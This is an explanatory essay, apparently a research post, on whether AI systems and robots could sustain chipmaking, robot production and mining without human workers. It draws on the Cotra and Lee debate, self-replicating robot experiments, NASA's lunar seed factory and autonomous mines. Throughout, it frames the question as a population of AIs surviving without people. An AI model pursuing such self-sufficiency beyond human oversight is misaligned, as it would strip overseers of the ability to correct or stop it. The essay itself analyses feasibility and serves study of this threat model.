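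Chipmakers are starting to put some of their workers' knowledge into software. Intel's AI agents search past faults for similar cases, and Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* lists storing the knowledge of retiring workers among the uses of AI. Software can easily record which settings prevent which problem. The feel of a properly fitted seal is harder to record, but a robot could learn it by fitting thousands of seals.

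The weak point is the long list of suppliers. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that companies may have less reason to train AI for the many small steps that come before the fab. A 40-person firm that makes one kind of valve won't pay for its own AI training program. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will learn most of these jobs together, much as language models learned to write code and essays from the same broad training. Her first reply therefore depends both on fabs being profitable and on robots being able to pick up trades nobody trained them for.

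**Learning it again by experiment.** People once learned all this without textbooks or finished machines, which supports the second reply. Engineers made the first integrated circuits in the late 1950s and took about six decades to get from there to today's leading fabs. AI systems that inherited working machines and the written record would start much further along.

An AI running a fab would still have to wait for the wafers, however fast it thinks. If a run takes three months and each one depends on the results of the last, ten runs take two and a half years. The fab can shorten this by testing many settings at once, or by running a wafer through only the steps in question. But it can't test everything this way, because some defects appear only after hundreds more steps or at full production. Leading fabs have needed one to two years to raise their yields, even with all their experts present,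 so that is a reasonable guess at the minimum for a fab that had lost its experts. It might need less time if it only had to restart an old process, and would need more if its suppliers had also lost their experts.

Lee's estimate of "decades" is therefore plausible for people who start with no experience, but it is a poor guide to how long AI systems would take if they had already done much of the work. The real disagreement between Lee and Cotra is whether AI systems will have done that work, including at the valve company.

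### Older and simpler chips

A population of AIs that had to survive without people might not need the most advanced chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on Nvidia's V100 chips, which TSMC made without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, ASML's most complicated product. The AIs could do without these machines and still have hardware that can run language models.

Using an older manufacturing process would take more chips and more electricity. According to Nvidia, a V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 300 watts. A B200, from 2024, can do about 2,250 trillion and uses 1,000 watts. Matching one B200 would take 18 V100s, which together would use 5.4 times as much power. Some of the difference comes from better design, so a new design made with the old process would narrow the gap.

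Going back to the V100 wouldn't simplify the fab much, however. The fab would still need neon, advanced lenses, very clean air and hundreds of steps. For a really simple fab, we would have to go back further, to the early 1990s or before, when chipmakers could print patterns with light from mercury lamps.

Intel's first Pentium processor, from 1993, had 3.1 million transistors, ran at up to 66 MHz and used about 15 watts. A very large modern processor has 100 billion transistors, as many as about 32,000 Pentiums. If it runs at 2 GHz, it also switches about 30 times as fast, so matching it would take nearly a million Pentiums. They would use about 15 megawatts, while the modern processor uses about a kilowatt. This comparison is crude because it ignores how well each chip uses its transistors and clock cycles, but it suggests that chips this old could not support anything like today's AI on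 a reasonable amount of power.

Simpler chips could still do a lot of other work. A chip that controls a motor, a pump or a power supply doesn't need billions of transistors, and plenty of factories still make such chips with processes that are decades old. A self-copying industry could make these itself and save its advanced chips for running AI. It would then need fewer advanced chips, but it would still have to learn to make them before its existing ones failed.

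Simple chips are also much easier to learn on. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, with features about as large as those of Intel's first processor from 1971. He had no clean room and built or repaired much of the equipment himself, although he bought wafers that already had their first layers. Simple chips take fewer steps to make, so each attempt is quicker and mistakes are easier to find. Cotra's idea of relearning by experiment would therefore work best with them. AI systems that had lost the ability to make advanced chips could start with simple ones and gradually move on to more complex ones, provided that enough of their existing chips lasted that long.

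Older fabs wouldn't provide much of a head start on making chips without people. Many have no overhead rails, and workers still carry the wafers from machine to machine by hand.

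## Making, assembling and repairing robots with robots

An industry without people would need robots for the manual work that people do in chip factories, such as carrying wafers and repairing pumps, and more robots to build and repair those robots. In laboratories, simple machines have assembled copies of themselves since the 1950s, but always from parts that people supplied. Copying itself is a greater achievement for a robot that has to make its modules from plastic and copper than for one that only has to join finished modules.

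### Copying with ready-made modules

The first known machine to copy itself was a set of blocks that Lionel Penrose and his son Roger described in 1957. As Freitas and Merkle explain, the blocks came in two shapes, A and B, and slid along a track. When someone shook the track, loose blocks bumped into one another without joining. But if someone first added a hooked-together pair, either AB or BA, its collisions with loose blocks produced more pairs in the same order.

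Lionel Penrose later made a version that worked on a flat surface. Its parts were columns of blocks with springs, levers and ratchets. A pair of columns picked up two loose ones, and the group of four then split down the middle into two pairs. The shapes of the parts determined how they joined and split. People made the parts, put together the first pair and supplied all the motion and energy by shaking them.

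Engineers at MIT built blocks that also drifted at random, on a shaking air table, but each had sensors, movable hooks and a small program that determined which neighbors it held on to. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) reports that chains of these blocks could copy themselves and throw out blocks that had joined by mistake.

Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, reported a robot made of identical cubes. It could fetch its own parts, so it didn't need shaking. According to Cornell University's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), each cube was about four inches wide and contained a motor, electromagnets and the complete program for copying. Each cube could swivel along a diagonal cut, so a stack of them could bend like an arm.

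To copy itself, a robot made of four stacked cubes first bent over and set its top cube on the table. It then picked up new cubes and added them to the first. Since a robot can't reach over another one of its own height, the unfinished copy helped by moving itself into position. The process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

Nobody had to steer the cubes, but people had built them and kept placing new ones at fixed "feeding stations". The table supplied electricity through metal contacts. The robot could follow a fixed routine because its surroundings were so orderly.

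The cubes came from the laboratory of Hod Lipson, who had earlier evolved crawling robots in simulation. His group later moved to Columbia University and tried a less orderly setting. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots from motorized bars. Each bar contains a battery and a small computer, and has a magnet at each end. It is 28 centimeters long and can stretch to 43. A single bar can only crawl forward and backward.

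In the main experiment, six bars crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope.

An operator steered the bars from a keyboard, and the researchers designed the ledge and slope to make the folding easier. Even so, they adjusted the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls, and the first tetrahedron formed on the sixth try after the last adjustment. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the bars often formed the flat shape but never the tetrahedron.

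A finished tetrahedron could also reach down from a platform and lift the pieces of another. Once the researchers had settled on a setup, this worked in three attempts out of ten. It usually failed because of operator mistakes, low batteries or lost wireless connections.

Wyder and colleagues also showed a simple repair. Each bar is programmed to let go when its battery runs low. When a tetrahedron's walking stick went through this routine, it dropped off and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron picked up a replacement and was walking again in just over six minutes. But the repair replaced a whole bar, which contains more than $200 worth of materials, and no robot recharged the old one.

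In October 2026, Lipson's group reported a complete copying process with a new kind of module. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a five-module robot called a "seal" that used magnets to collect five loose modules. The new modules folded into a second seal, and the two robots pulled apart. A three-module "trilobite" copied itself in the same way. Each module contained two motors, a battery and a small computer.

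A person again did the steering, though the final separation was automatic. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body shape and haven't tested whether a copy can make another copy. It should be physically able to, since it has the same modules as its parent, but one success per shape doesn't show how often the process would fail over many generations.

Each of Lipson's modules is nearly a complete robot, so these machines leave the hard manufacturing to whoever supplies the parts, the shortcut that von Neumann warned about. They do show that people needn't do the assembly if engineers design the parts to be easy to join.

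### Printing the parts

RepRap is a 3D printer that engineers at the University of Bath developed with volunteers. It builds objects in layers by squeezing melted plastic filament through a nozzle. Jones, Haufe and colleagues report in *RepRap* that by May 2008 one of these printers had made all but one of the plastic parts for another. The second printer made the remaining part, a belt tensioner, for itself in about 20 minutes. People assembled the second printer and adjusted it until it printed as accurately as the first.

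People also supplied everything that wasn't plastic, including motors, bearings, wiring and control boards from ordinary factories. A RepRap prints only 13% of its own parts, or 48% if we leave out the nuts, bolts and washers, which make up about 73% of the total. Neither percentage measures how much of the difficult work the printer does, because a plastic bracket and an electric motor each count as one part.

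The printer was deliberately designed to leave assembly to people. Jones and colleagues compare it to Samuel Butler's example of clover, which needs bees to reproduce, with the printer's owners as the bees. The printer is accurate and tireless but can't put parts together, which people do easily. In return, it makes useful objects for them. The printers multiplied quickly this way, reaching about 2,500 within a year and a half. But they still depend on people for assembly, so this approach doesn't bring machines closer to reproducing without people.

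Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has been trying to 3D-print a motor. Ellery argues in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020) that this would be a large step, because diggers, pumps, robot arms and 3D printers are all arrangements of motors with sensors and controls. A machine that could make motors could therefore make the moving parts of most other machines.

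The coils have been the hardest part. They need to carry a large current, and plastic mixed with copper particles melted when Ellery tried it. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes a later motor whose main parts were all printed. The rotor core was plastic filled with iron particles, the magnets were magnetic powder glued together by a printer, and the coils were layers of copper. People assembled the motor by hand. It ran poorly because the coils didn't pack enough turns of copper into the available space.

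MIT researchers have since reduced the assembly work by equipping a single printer with four nozzles for different kinds of material. It printed a motor in about three hours from five materials costing about 50 cents in total. According to MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines*, the motor worked as well as similar ones or better, and only had to be magnetized after printing. However, it moves in a straight line, and the researchers have yet to print a motor that turns, which most robot joints need.

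Robots can assemble copies of themselves from motors that people supply, and printers can make simple motors from materials that people supply. Nobody has yet built a robot that can both make the motors and assemble the copies. Such a robot would still need chips and batteries from elsewhere.

### Factories where robots make robots

Different machines can share the work of an industry, so no single machine has to do everything. In 1980, Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, announced a plant where robots would help make robots under about 100 supervisors. By the early 2000s, its robots were building about 50 robots a day and could run for up to 30 days without supervision. A factory that can run alone for a month still depends on people if they have to restock and repair it afterward.

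Some of its successors make humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies. The Chinese company UBTECH started production at a factory in Liuzhou on September 12, 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the factory can make 10,000 humanoids a year and that one leaves the line every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, so one shift a day would be enough. Running around the clock, the line could make more than 50,000 a year if it had enough parts.

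*China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that robots at the plant "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage, while Siemens software manages production. Headlines about the plant go further and describe robots building robots. The headline of *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) uses similar language about an Agile Robots plant. The phrase can describe anything from a robot that carries boxes to one that does all the assembly.

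Staffing is a better guide to the human work needed to make a robot. The American company Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its humanoid robot factory, and make 10,000 robots a year there. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 100 hours of human work per robot, not counting the work of making the parts. But these figures are plans, and in early 2026 the factory was making only about 150 to 500 robots a year.

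Cheap human help may keep factories from automating the last jobs. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee points out that a robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task if someone puts a box of parts next to it. A humanoid could fetch the box, but it costs more and breaks down more often than a simpler machine. Lee therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time. He would see a rapid spread of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, because they could do the odd jobs that fixed robots leave to people.

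### How many robots, and what limits the number

The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organization Epoch AI. Production of humanoids had been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend because it started from a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity rather than useful work.

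If demand suddenly rose, the first shortage would probably be of *reducers*. These are precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output of each part by the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs:

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year, at current output |
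|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gear down motors in joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gear down motors in joints such as the elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Gear down motors where space is tight, such as the wrists | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measure twisting force | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
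| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4,545,000 |

For example, manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year. The robot needs six, so that is enough for about 500,000 robots a year, or about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. The actual limit is currently lower because other industries also buy these reducers. Cameras, ordinary bearings and batteries are too plentiful to limit production.

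The gears should be much easier to make in larger numbers than chips, because gear makers work to tolerances of micrometers instead of nanometers and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think very strong demand could multiply it by 10 to 30. More dexterous robots would use up some of the increase. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators, the motorized units that move its joints. If other companies copied this design, the number of these gears per robot could triple or more.

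Building a factory also takes time, usually 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine if the company is in a hurry. In Western countries it generally takes two years or more, but a company there could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building them would take 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

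Denain and Rivière think that if humanoids suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people build and run the factories. If robots could help, growth might speed up, but only after the first few waves of production had provided enough robots to make a difference.

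### Hands and touch

All this assumes that the robots can do the work, and Lee doubts that today's humanoids have good enough bodies for it. A human hand has many touch sensors, moves in many directions and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Lee thinks the dancing that impresses people is easier for a robot than handling objects.

In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier summarized a further objection from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners. He argues that engineers don't have sensors that can record what a human hand feels, so they can't train AI to use touch as people do. Collier also mentioned a common reply, that a robot might not need human touch, just as a self-driving car can make up for weaker vision with radar and laser sensors. A robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared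 ones.

Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, says more firmly that hardware is not the bottleneck. Binder's best evidence is the work machines already do under human control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a machine can do skilled work with a person at the controls, its hardware must be good enough for that work, and better software could replace the person.

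This argument is strong for jobs that people have done by remote control but weaker for other jobs, because people choose remote control for jobs it suits and often design special tools for those jobs. Lipson's robots only partly fit the argument. Their operator found them hard to control, as Binder might expect, but some attempts failed because of batteries or wireless connections.

Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. The hook has no sense of touch, although its wearer can feel some of the force through the cable. Robot hands are already better than the hook in many ways. Robots also don't have to use tools made for hands, since a factory can mount a drill directly on a robot's arm.

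Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps if machines were redesigned with bigger knobs. There is therefore less dispute about new factories, which engineers can design for robots from the start. The harder cases are existing mines and chip factories, and repairs of all kinds. Repair is less predictable than assembly because a broken machine may have a bent panel or a bolt that won't turn.

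Recent progress in robotics gives Cotra and Binder some support. Developers now train AI on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. According to Binder, robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, so these jobs don't require human-quality hands.

Long jobs are harder because small error rates add up, as they do in a chip factory. A robot that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would complete 50 steps in a row only 13% of the time (0.96^50 ≈ 0.13). If it noticed each failure and could safely try once more, the figure would rise to about 92%. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them. Recovery is easy when a part slips out of a gripper, but not when the robot has stripped a thread or snapped a connector.

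Language models can also supply some of the high-level control. Binder reports that they now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. This is some evidence for Binder's view that an AI built for thinking can also operate a body. It doesn't answer Brooks's objection, because an AI can decide what a robot should do next without being able to feel an object slipping.

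Cotra suggests settling part of the dispute by asking whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, engineers know how to build one and only have to make it cheaper, which they usually manage as production grows. If not, better AI may have to invent such a hand before it can use one.

### Whether robots can replace themselves before they wear out

Robots have to do enough work in their lifetimes to replace themselves, and even one with perfect hands might not last long enough to do so. Lee contrasts a typical prototype, which costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, with a human body, which can work for 10 to 30 years.

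Suppose a robot works *H* hours before it is beyond repair, and making a new one takes *h* hours of robot work. The second number includes work across the whole supply chain, from digging up ore to testing the finished robot. If robots spend all their time making robots, each one produces

*H* ÷ *h*

new robots in its lifetime. The population can grow only if this ratio is more than 1. At exactly 1 the robots just replace themselves, and below 1 they die out, however skilled they are.

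If *H* is 8,000 and *h* is 2,000, the ratio is 4, so 1,000 robots could make 4,000, which could make 16,000. But if breakdowns cut *H* to 1,500, the ratio is 0.75. The 1,000 robots would make 750, and those would make about 560.

Nobody has measured *h* for a humanoid, but some figures suggest a rough range. RoboFab's plans imply 100 hours of human work per robot in the final factory. The staffing estimate for 10 million robots a year implies only 8 to 24 hours, because large factories use labor more efficiently. Making the parts and materials takes the rest of the work, and the robot's price roughly indicates how much.

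Binder uses the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. If the robot's whole price went to wages at that rate, it would pay for 1,000 hours of work. Some of the price goes to profits and other non-wage items, which lowers the number, but many workers in the supply chain earn much less than $30 an hour, which raises it. At $5 an hour, the same money would buy 6,000 hours. Robots may also be slower than people, and if they took twice as long, *h* would double. An *h* of 2,000 is therefore a reasonable example but could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more.

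An *H* of 8,000 means 11 months of nonstop work, or four years of 40-hour weeks. That is modest for an industrial machine but long for the prototypes Lee describes.

Robots would also have other work to do, such as looking after power stations and data centers. If they spent only half their time making robots, the ratio of 4 would fall to 2. If they spent a quarter, it would fall to 1, and the population would stop growing.

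In the shrinking population, a robot became scrap after 1,500 hours. Suppose other robots could instead repair it every 1,500 hours, with each repair taking 100 hours of work, including the spare parts. It would need five repairs, or 500 hours of work, to reach 8,000 hours. The ratio would then be 8,000 ÷ (2,000 + 500), or 3.2, and the population would grow quickly again.

A robot population can grow even if its robots break down often. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. If it works around the clock, it will need 47 repairs to reach 8,000 hours. With an *h* of 2,000, the population can still grow as long as the average repair takes less than about 128 hours of robot work. Replacing an elbow motor should take far less than that, even counting the work of making the motor.

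Lee argues that nobody would buy such a robot. A company compares the cost of a robot with the cost of hiring a person, but a population of robots without people only has to produce more robots than it loses. A robot could therefore be good enough to sustain such a population but too expensive to compete with human workers. That would still delay self-sufficiency, because while people are in charge, companies will build large numbers of robots only if they expect to profit.

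Six years before the conversation, Lee visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus. The robots worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that they needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, and that paying people to maintain them left little profit.

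Modules can make repairs easier, as Wyder and colleagues' tetrahedron showed. A robot that can unclip a whole forearm doesn't have to find the worn gear inside it. Another machine still has to repair the forearm or make a new one, but it can do this delicate work in a workshop, where the light is good, the tools are fixed in place and it can take its time.

The calculation also assumes that robots can do every job in the supply chain. If they can't make one essential part, such as a control chip, no amount of extra work will produce a complete robot. A stockpile could hide the problem for a while. With chips for 100,000 robots, a small population could keep growing for several generations before the chips ran out.

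## Mining and refining the raw materials

The robots that have copied themselves in laboratories started with finished modules. A system with material closure would have to start with rock. In 1980 the NASA study group that designed a self-copying lunar factory proposed getting there in four stages, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) set out in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*:

1. A robot builds a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy then builds another.
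2. The robot also builds other useful things from supplied parts.
3. The robot gets only metal ingots, bars and sheets, so it needs machines that make parts, including the parts of those machines.
4. The system gets only ores and soil.

The group expected the third stage to be much harder than the first two, and the fourth to be the hardest. Lipson's seal-shaped robot has so far managed only the first half of the first stage.

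### A factory on the Moon

The group designed a seed factory for the Moon to show that the fourth stage was possible. They chose a mass of 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would unpack the factory into a disk 120 meters across and dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around it. They would fill the inner edge of the pit with waste, and the factory would grow outward over the filled ground.

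| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio beacons that help robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil with focused sunlight to make a stone floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, level the ground, dump waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Separates soil into elements and makes acids and other chemicals | 15–76 |
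| Fabrication | Casts and cuts parts, makes wire and electronics | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, joins them and repairs the factory | 6–7 |
| Central computer | Directs the work | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity from a roof of solar cells | 22 |

These estimates total 63 to 146 tons. A 100-ton factory fits within that range, but the range is wide, mostly because the mass of the chemical plant is uncertain by a factor of five.

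The mining robots, which resemble front loaders, tip soil into hoppers at the edge of the factory. The chemical plant mixes the powdered soil with a liquid and applies a voltage to separate the minerals. Hydrofluoric acid then breaks the minerals down. The silicon leaves as a gas, and the metals stay behind as fluoride salts. Sodium removes the fluorine, leaving pure aluminum, iron, magnesium or titanium, and the plant recovers the sodium for reuse.

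The fabrication machines pour metal or molten rock into molds, and lasers finish the parts that have to fit closely. Assembly robots join the parts, and mobile robots carry the assembled pieces to the edge of the factory to extend it, or use them for repairs. The central computer can run the whole factory, though the group noted that people on Earth could also operate it by remote control.

The design is least convincing on chips. Its fabrication machines weigh at most about 20 tons in total, and they must make both the electronics and the castings. A single EUV lithography machine now weighs more than the whole seed, though chips were far simpler in 1980.

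### Cutting the list of elements

American industry commonly uses 84 elements. Lunar soil contains nearly all of them, but many only in traces, so a factory that needed them all would have to process a huge amount of soil. For any one element,

kilograms of soil per kilogram of product = share of the product ÷ (share of the soil × fraction recovered).

Suppose a machine is 1% copper. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, and the group assumed that the plant could recover 93% of each element. The factory would then need about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. If the machine is also 10% aluminum, the aluminum requires only 1.6 kilograms of soil, because it makes up nearly 7% of the soil. The plant can extract one element after another from the same soil, so the total needed depends on whichever element requires the most soil.

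Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much soil is needed per kilogram of product for three lists of elements. The full list of 84, in the proportions that American industry used them, requires 2,984 kilograms. A list of 28 lowers this only to 1,631 kilograms, and the lunar factory's own list of 18 lowers it to 45.

The designers planned to process about 4,000 tons of soil a year. At that rate, digging enough soil to copy a 100-ton factory with all 84 elements would take about 75 years. The study's chemistry appendix, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, gives a range of 100 to 1,000 years. An earlier design for a system fed on asteroid rock needed 26,800 kilograms of rock per kilogram of product and 500 years to copy itself.

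To shorten the list, the group applied their gap-filling procedure to materials. They started with the materials essential to the factory's structures, electronics and magnets, then kept adding whatever was needed to produce those already listed. For example, chips need a little boron, and extracting boron requires sulfuric acid. Chemical plants on Earth usually make that acid using platinum or a vanadium compound as a catalyst. Both are rare on the Moon, so the group proposed iron oxide or powdered ceramic instead.

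The process ended with a list of 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 other chemicals. The factory would use aluminum wire instead of copper, which is not on the list, and insulate it with thread spun from molten rock.

A procedure like this may never end. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, a list of parts stops growing if making each part requires, on average, less than one further new part. With an average of one half, 100 parts require 50 more, which require 25 more, and the total approaches 200. With an average of one or more, the list grows forever. Earth's industry shows that some finite list is enough, but Freitas and Gilbreath say the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

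### A copy every year

The group chose one copy a year as a trial value, like the 100 tons, and then checked whether the equipment could meet it. They assumed each kilogram of product would require 40 kilograms of soil, slightly less than Freitas and Zachary's 45. That comes to 4,000 tons of soil a year, or 11 tons a day, which is a small amount for a mine.

Most elements would be plentiful at that rate, but there would be barely enough hydrogen. A year's soil would yield about 200 kilograms. The factory's water and ammonia would take two-thirds of that, and its acids and other chemicals most of the rest, leaving 5% for spills and leaks. One bad leak could stop the factory. Possible remedies in the appendix include using less hydrogen, digging more soil, finding soil richer in hydrogen, accepting slower growth, or sending small amounts from Earth.

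If the first year were spent on setup and the number of factories then doubled every year, there would be 512 after ten years. If the factories cooperated, two could build a third in six months, those three could build a fourth in four months, and so on. After ten years there would be about 12,000 factories, producing more than a million tons a year. But these are working years, and the study's growth table counts each as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night.

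The group called the design a proof of principle. They did not add up the elements in every machine or show that every chemical step would work at the required scale. The study makes a good case that the Moon has the right ingredients, but a weaker one that 100 tons of equipment could turn them into another 100 tons in a year.

### Importing the hardest parts

Supplying most of a factory's mass is much easier than supplying all of it. For all three lists of elements, Freitas and Zachary found that the factory could supply over 90% of its material from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Supplying the last few percent too would take ten to a thousand or more times as much soil. They concluded that it might be cheaper to send this remainder from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

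*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes starting with a factory that can't copy itself. The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tons and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth operate the robots, despite a round-trip signal delay of about two and a half seconds.

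The second generation of equipment is worse than the first because the refinery can make only crude alloys, and machines made from them have to weigh 2.5 times as much to be strong enough. Metzger and colleagues compare these machines to those of the 1700s. Each later generation makes better materials and more complicated machines, until the lunar industry reaches today's level of technology.

Earth first sends the Moon complete machines, then boxes of electronics, and then mainly chips and the more delicate parts of the robots. The third generation of equipment gets 90% of its electronics from the Moon, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth 100%. If the industry grows slowly, rockets land 12 tons over about 20 years, and the Moon ends up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. If it grows as fast as it can, it needs 41 tons from Earth and ends up with as much as 40,000 tons of equipment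 and 100,000 robots.

This is an easier start because a small factory needs few imports and can begin with simple products. The Moon also has better raw materials than the NASA group expected. Since 1980, spacecraft have found ice near its poles that contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, so hydrogen may no longer be the tightest limit.

But partial closure gets harder to sustain as the industry grows. If a factory imports 5% of its mass, a 100-ton copy needs 5 tons from outside, but a million tons of new factories need 50,000. Metzger and colleagues calculate that within a few decades even the tiny chips would be too expensive to launch. They therefore propose that robots build lithography machines on the Moon, with imported chips inside, so that the industry can start making its own chips.

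That is also the weakest part of the plan. The model tracks mass, energy and time, and assumes that robots can build lithography machines as easily as people do. The results also depend heavily on speed. The main scenarios assume printers that make half a kilogram of parts an hour, whereas commercial ones made 0.10 to 0.15. At the slower speed, each generation could take up to ten years to make the next. If the robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass landed in the faster scenario would double to about 83 tons.

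### Driverless mines on Earth

An industry on Earth would start with much better ore than one on the Moon. Copper mines typically dig rock that contains about 0.5% copper, roughly 350 times as much as lunar soil. Air and water supply oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. But good ores of different elements are usually far apart, so machines would have to run many mines and move the products between them.

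Machines already do much of the digging and hauling at some mines. The mining company Rio Tinto has more than 360 self-driving trucks at its 17 iron ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, about 84% of its trucks there, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. Nearly 40 drills also run autonomously. Staff in Perth, 1,500 kilometers away, guide the machines and control parts of the processing plants and ports.

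Driverless trains about 2.4 kilometers long carry the ore to the coast. People in Perth set the routes, and computers then drive the trains, as Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* explains. An average round trip covers about 800 kilometers and takes 40 hours, including loading and unloading, according to Rio Tinto. The company no longer has to drive crews out to meet trains mid-journey, which used to take almost 1.5 million kilometers of road travel a year.

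The number of autonomous haul trucks is growing quickly, especially in China. China had 562 in July 2024 and 2,090 a year later, the trade publication Mining Technology reported. By July 2026 it had 3,843 of the world's 5,684, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). These figures include trucks equipped to drive themselves that may still have drivers.

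Most mines are much less automated than Rio Tinto's. According to Mining Technology, 4.2% of the trucks, surface drills and underground loaders in the world's mines are autonomous or autonomous-ready. But mines can convert their existing trucks to run autonomously. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tons of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Pitts (2026) describes a similar conversion of 33 trucks at the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona.

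### What miners still do

Driving suits automation because it is repetitive and a mine can keep other traffic off its roads. The remaining jobs are more varied.

Aircraft and satellites survey the ground for new deposits, and software helps pick out promising places. Geologists decide where to drill, and crews set up the rigs and examine the rock they bring up. This reliance on people matters less at first, because an industry that took over existing mines could run them for years before it needed new ones.

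Blasting is only partly automated. A drill can make a pattern of holes by itself, but people usually load the explosives, connect the detonators and check that nobody is nearby. If some charges fail to go off, someone has to find them and make them safe.

Many mine workers do maintenance. Driverless trucks still get flat tires, and each tire on the largest trucks is nearly four meters tall. Mechanics also weld cracked frames, replace hoses and free jammed conveyor belts, often in heat and dust. Autonomous mines also need people to clean and repair their sensors.

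Refineries already run mostly from control rooms. At Rio Tinto's Kennecott copper mine in Utah, AI adjusts how the plant batches its material to recover more copper, according to the business school IMD. People still handle unusual situations, unblock pipes and replace the heat-resistant bricks that line the furnaces.

People in Perth already do some of the work for a mine 1,500 kilometers away, and better software could take over that remote work. Whether machines could also do the mechanic's job depends on how capable robots become. Cleanliness matters less in a mine than in a chip factory, since a robot can leave dust on a truck engine without ruining it. But mines are remote and their breakdowns are irregular, so repairs may be among the scattered last tasks that Lee expects to be hard to automate.

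### From quartz to silicon

A mine's product is seldom ready to use. Chipmaking, for instance, needs quartz for two purposes, and they call for different grades.

The silicon in the chips comes from fairly ordinary quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. A furnace heats lumps of it with coal or another source of carbon to about 2,000 °C, and the carbon takes away the oxygen:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

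The result is about 99% silicon, which is far too impure for chips. A chemical plant combines it with hydrogen chloride to make a liquid, trichlorosilane, and distills the liquid to remove impurities. It then passes the vapor and hydrogen over hot rods. The silicon that builds up on the rods is pure enough to melt and grow into a crystal.

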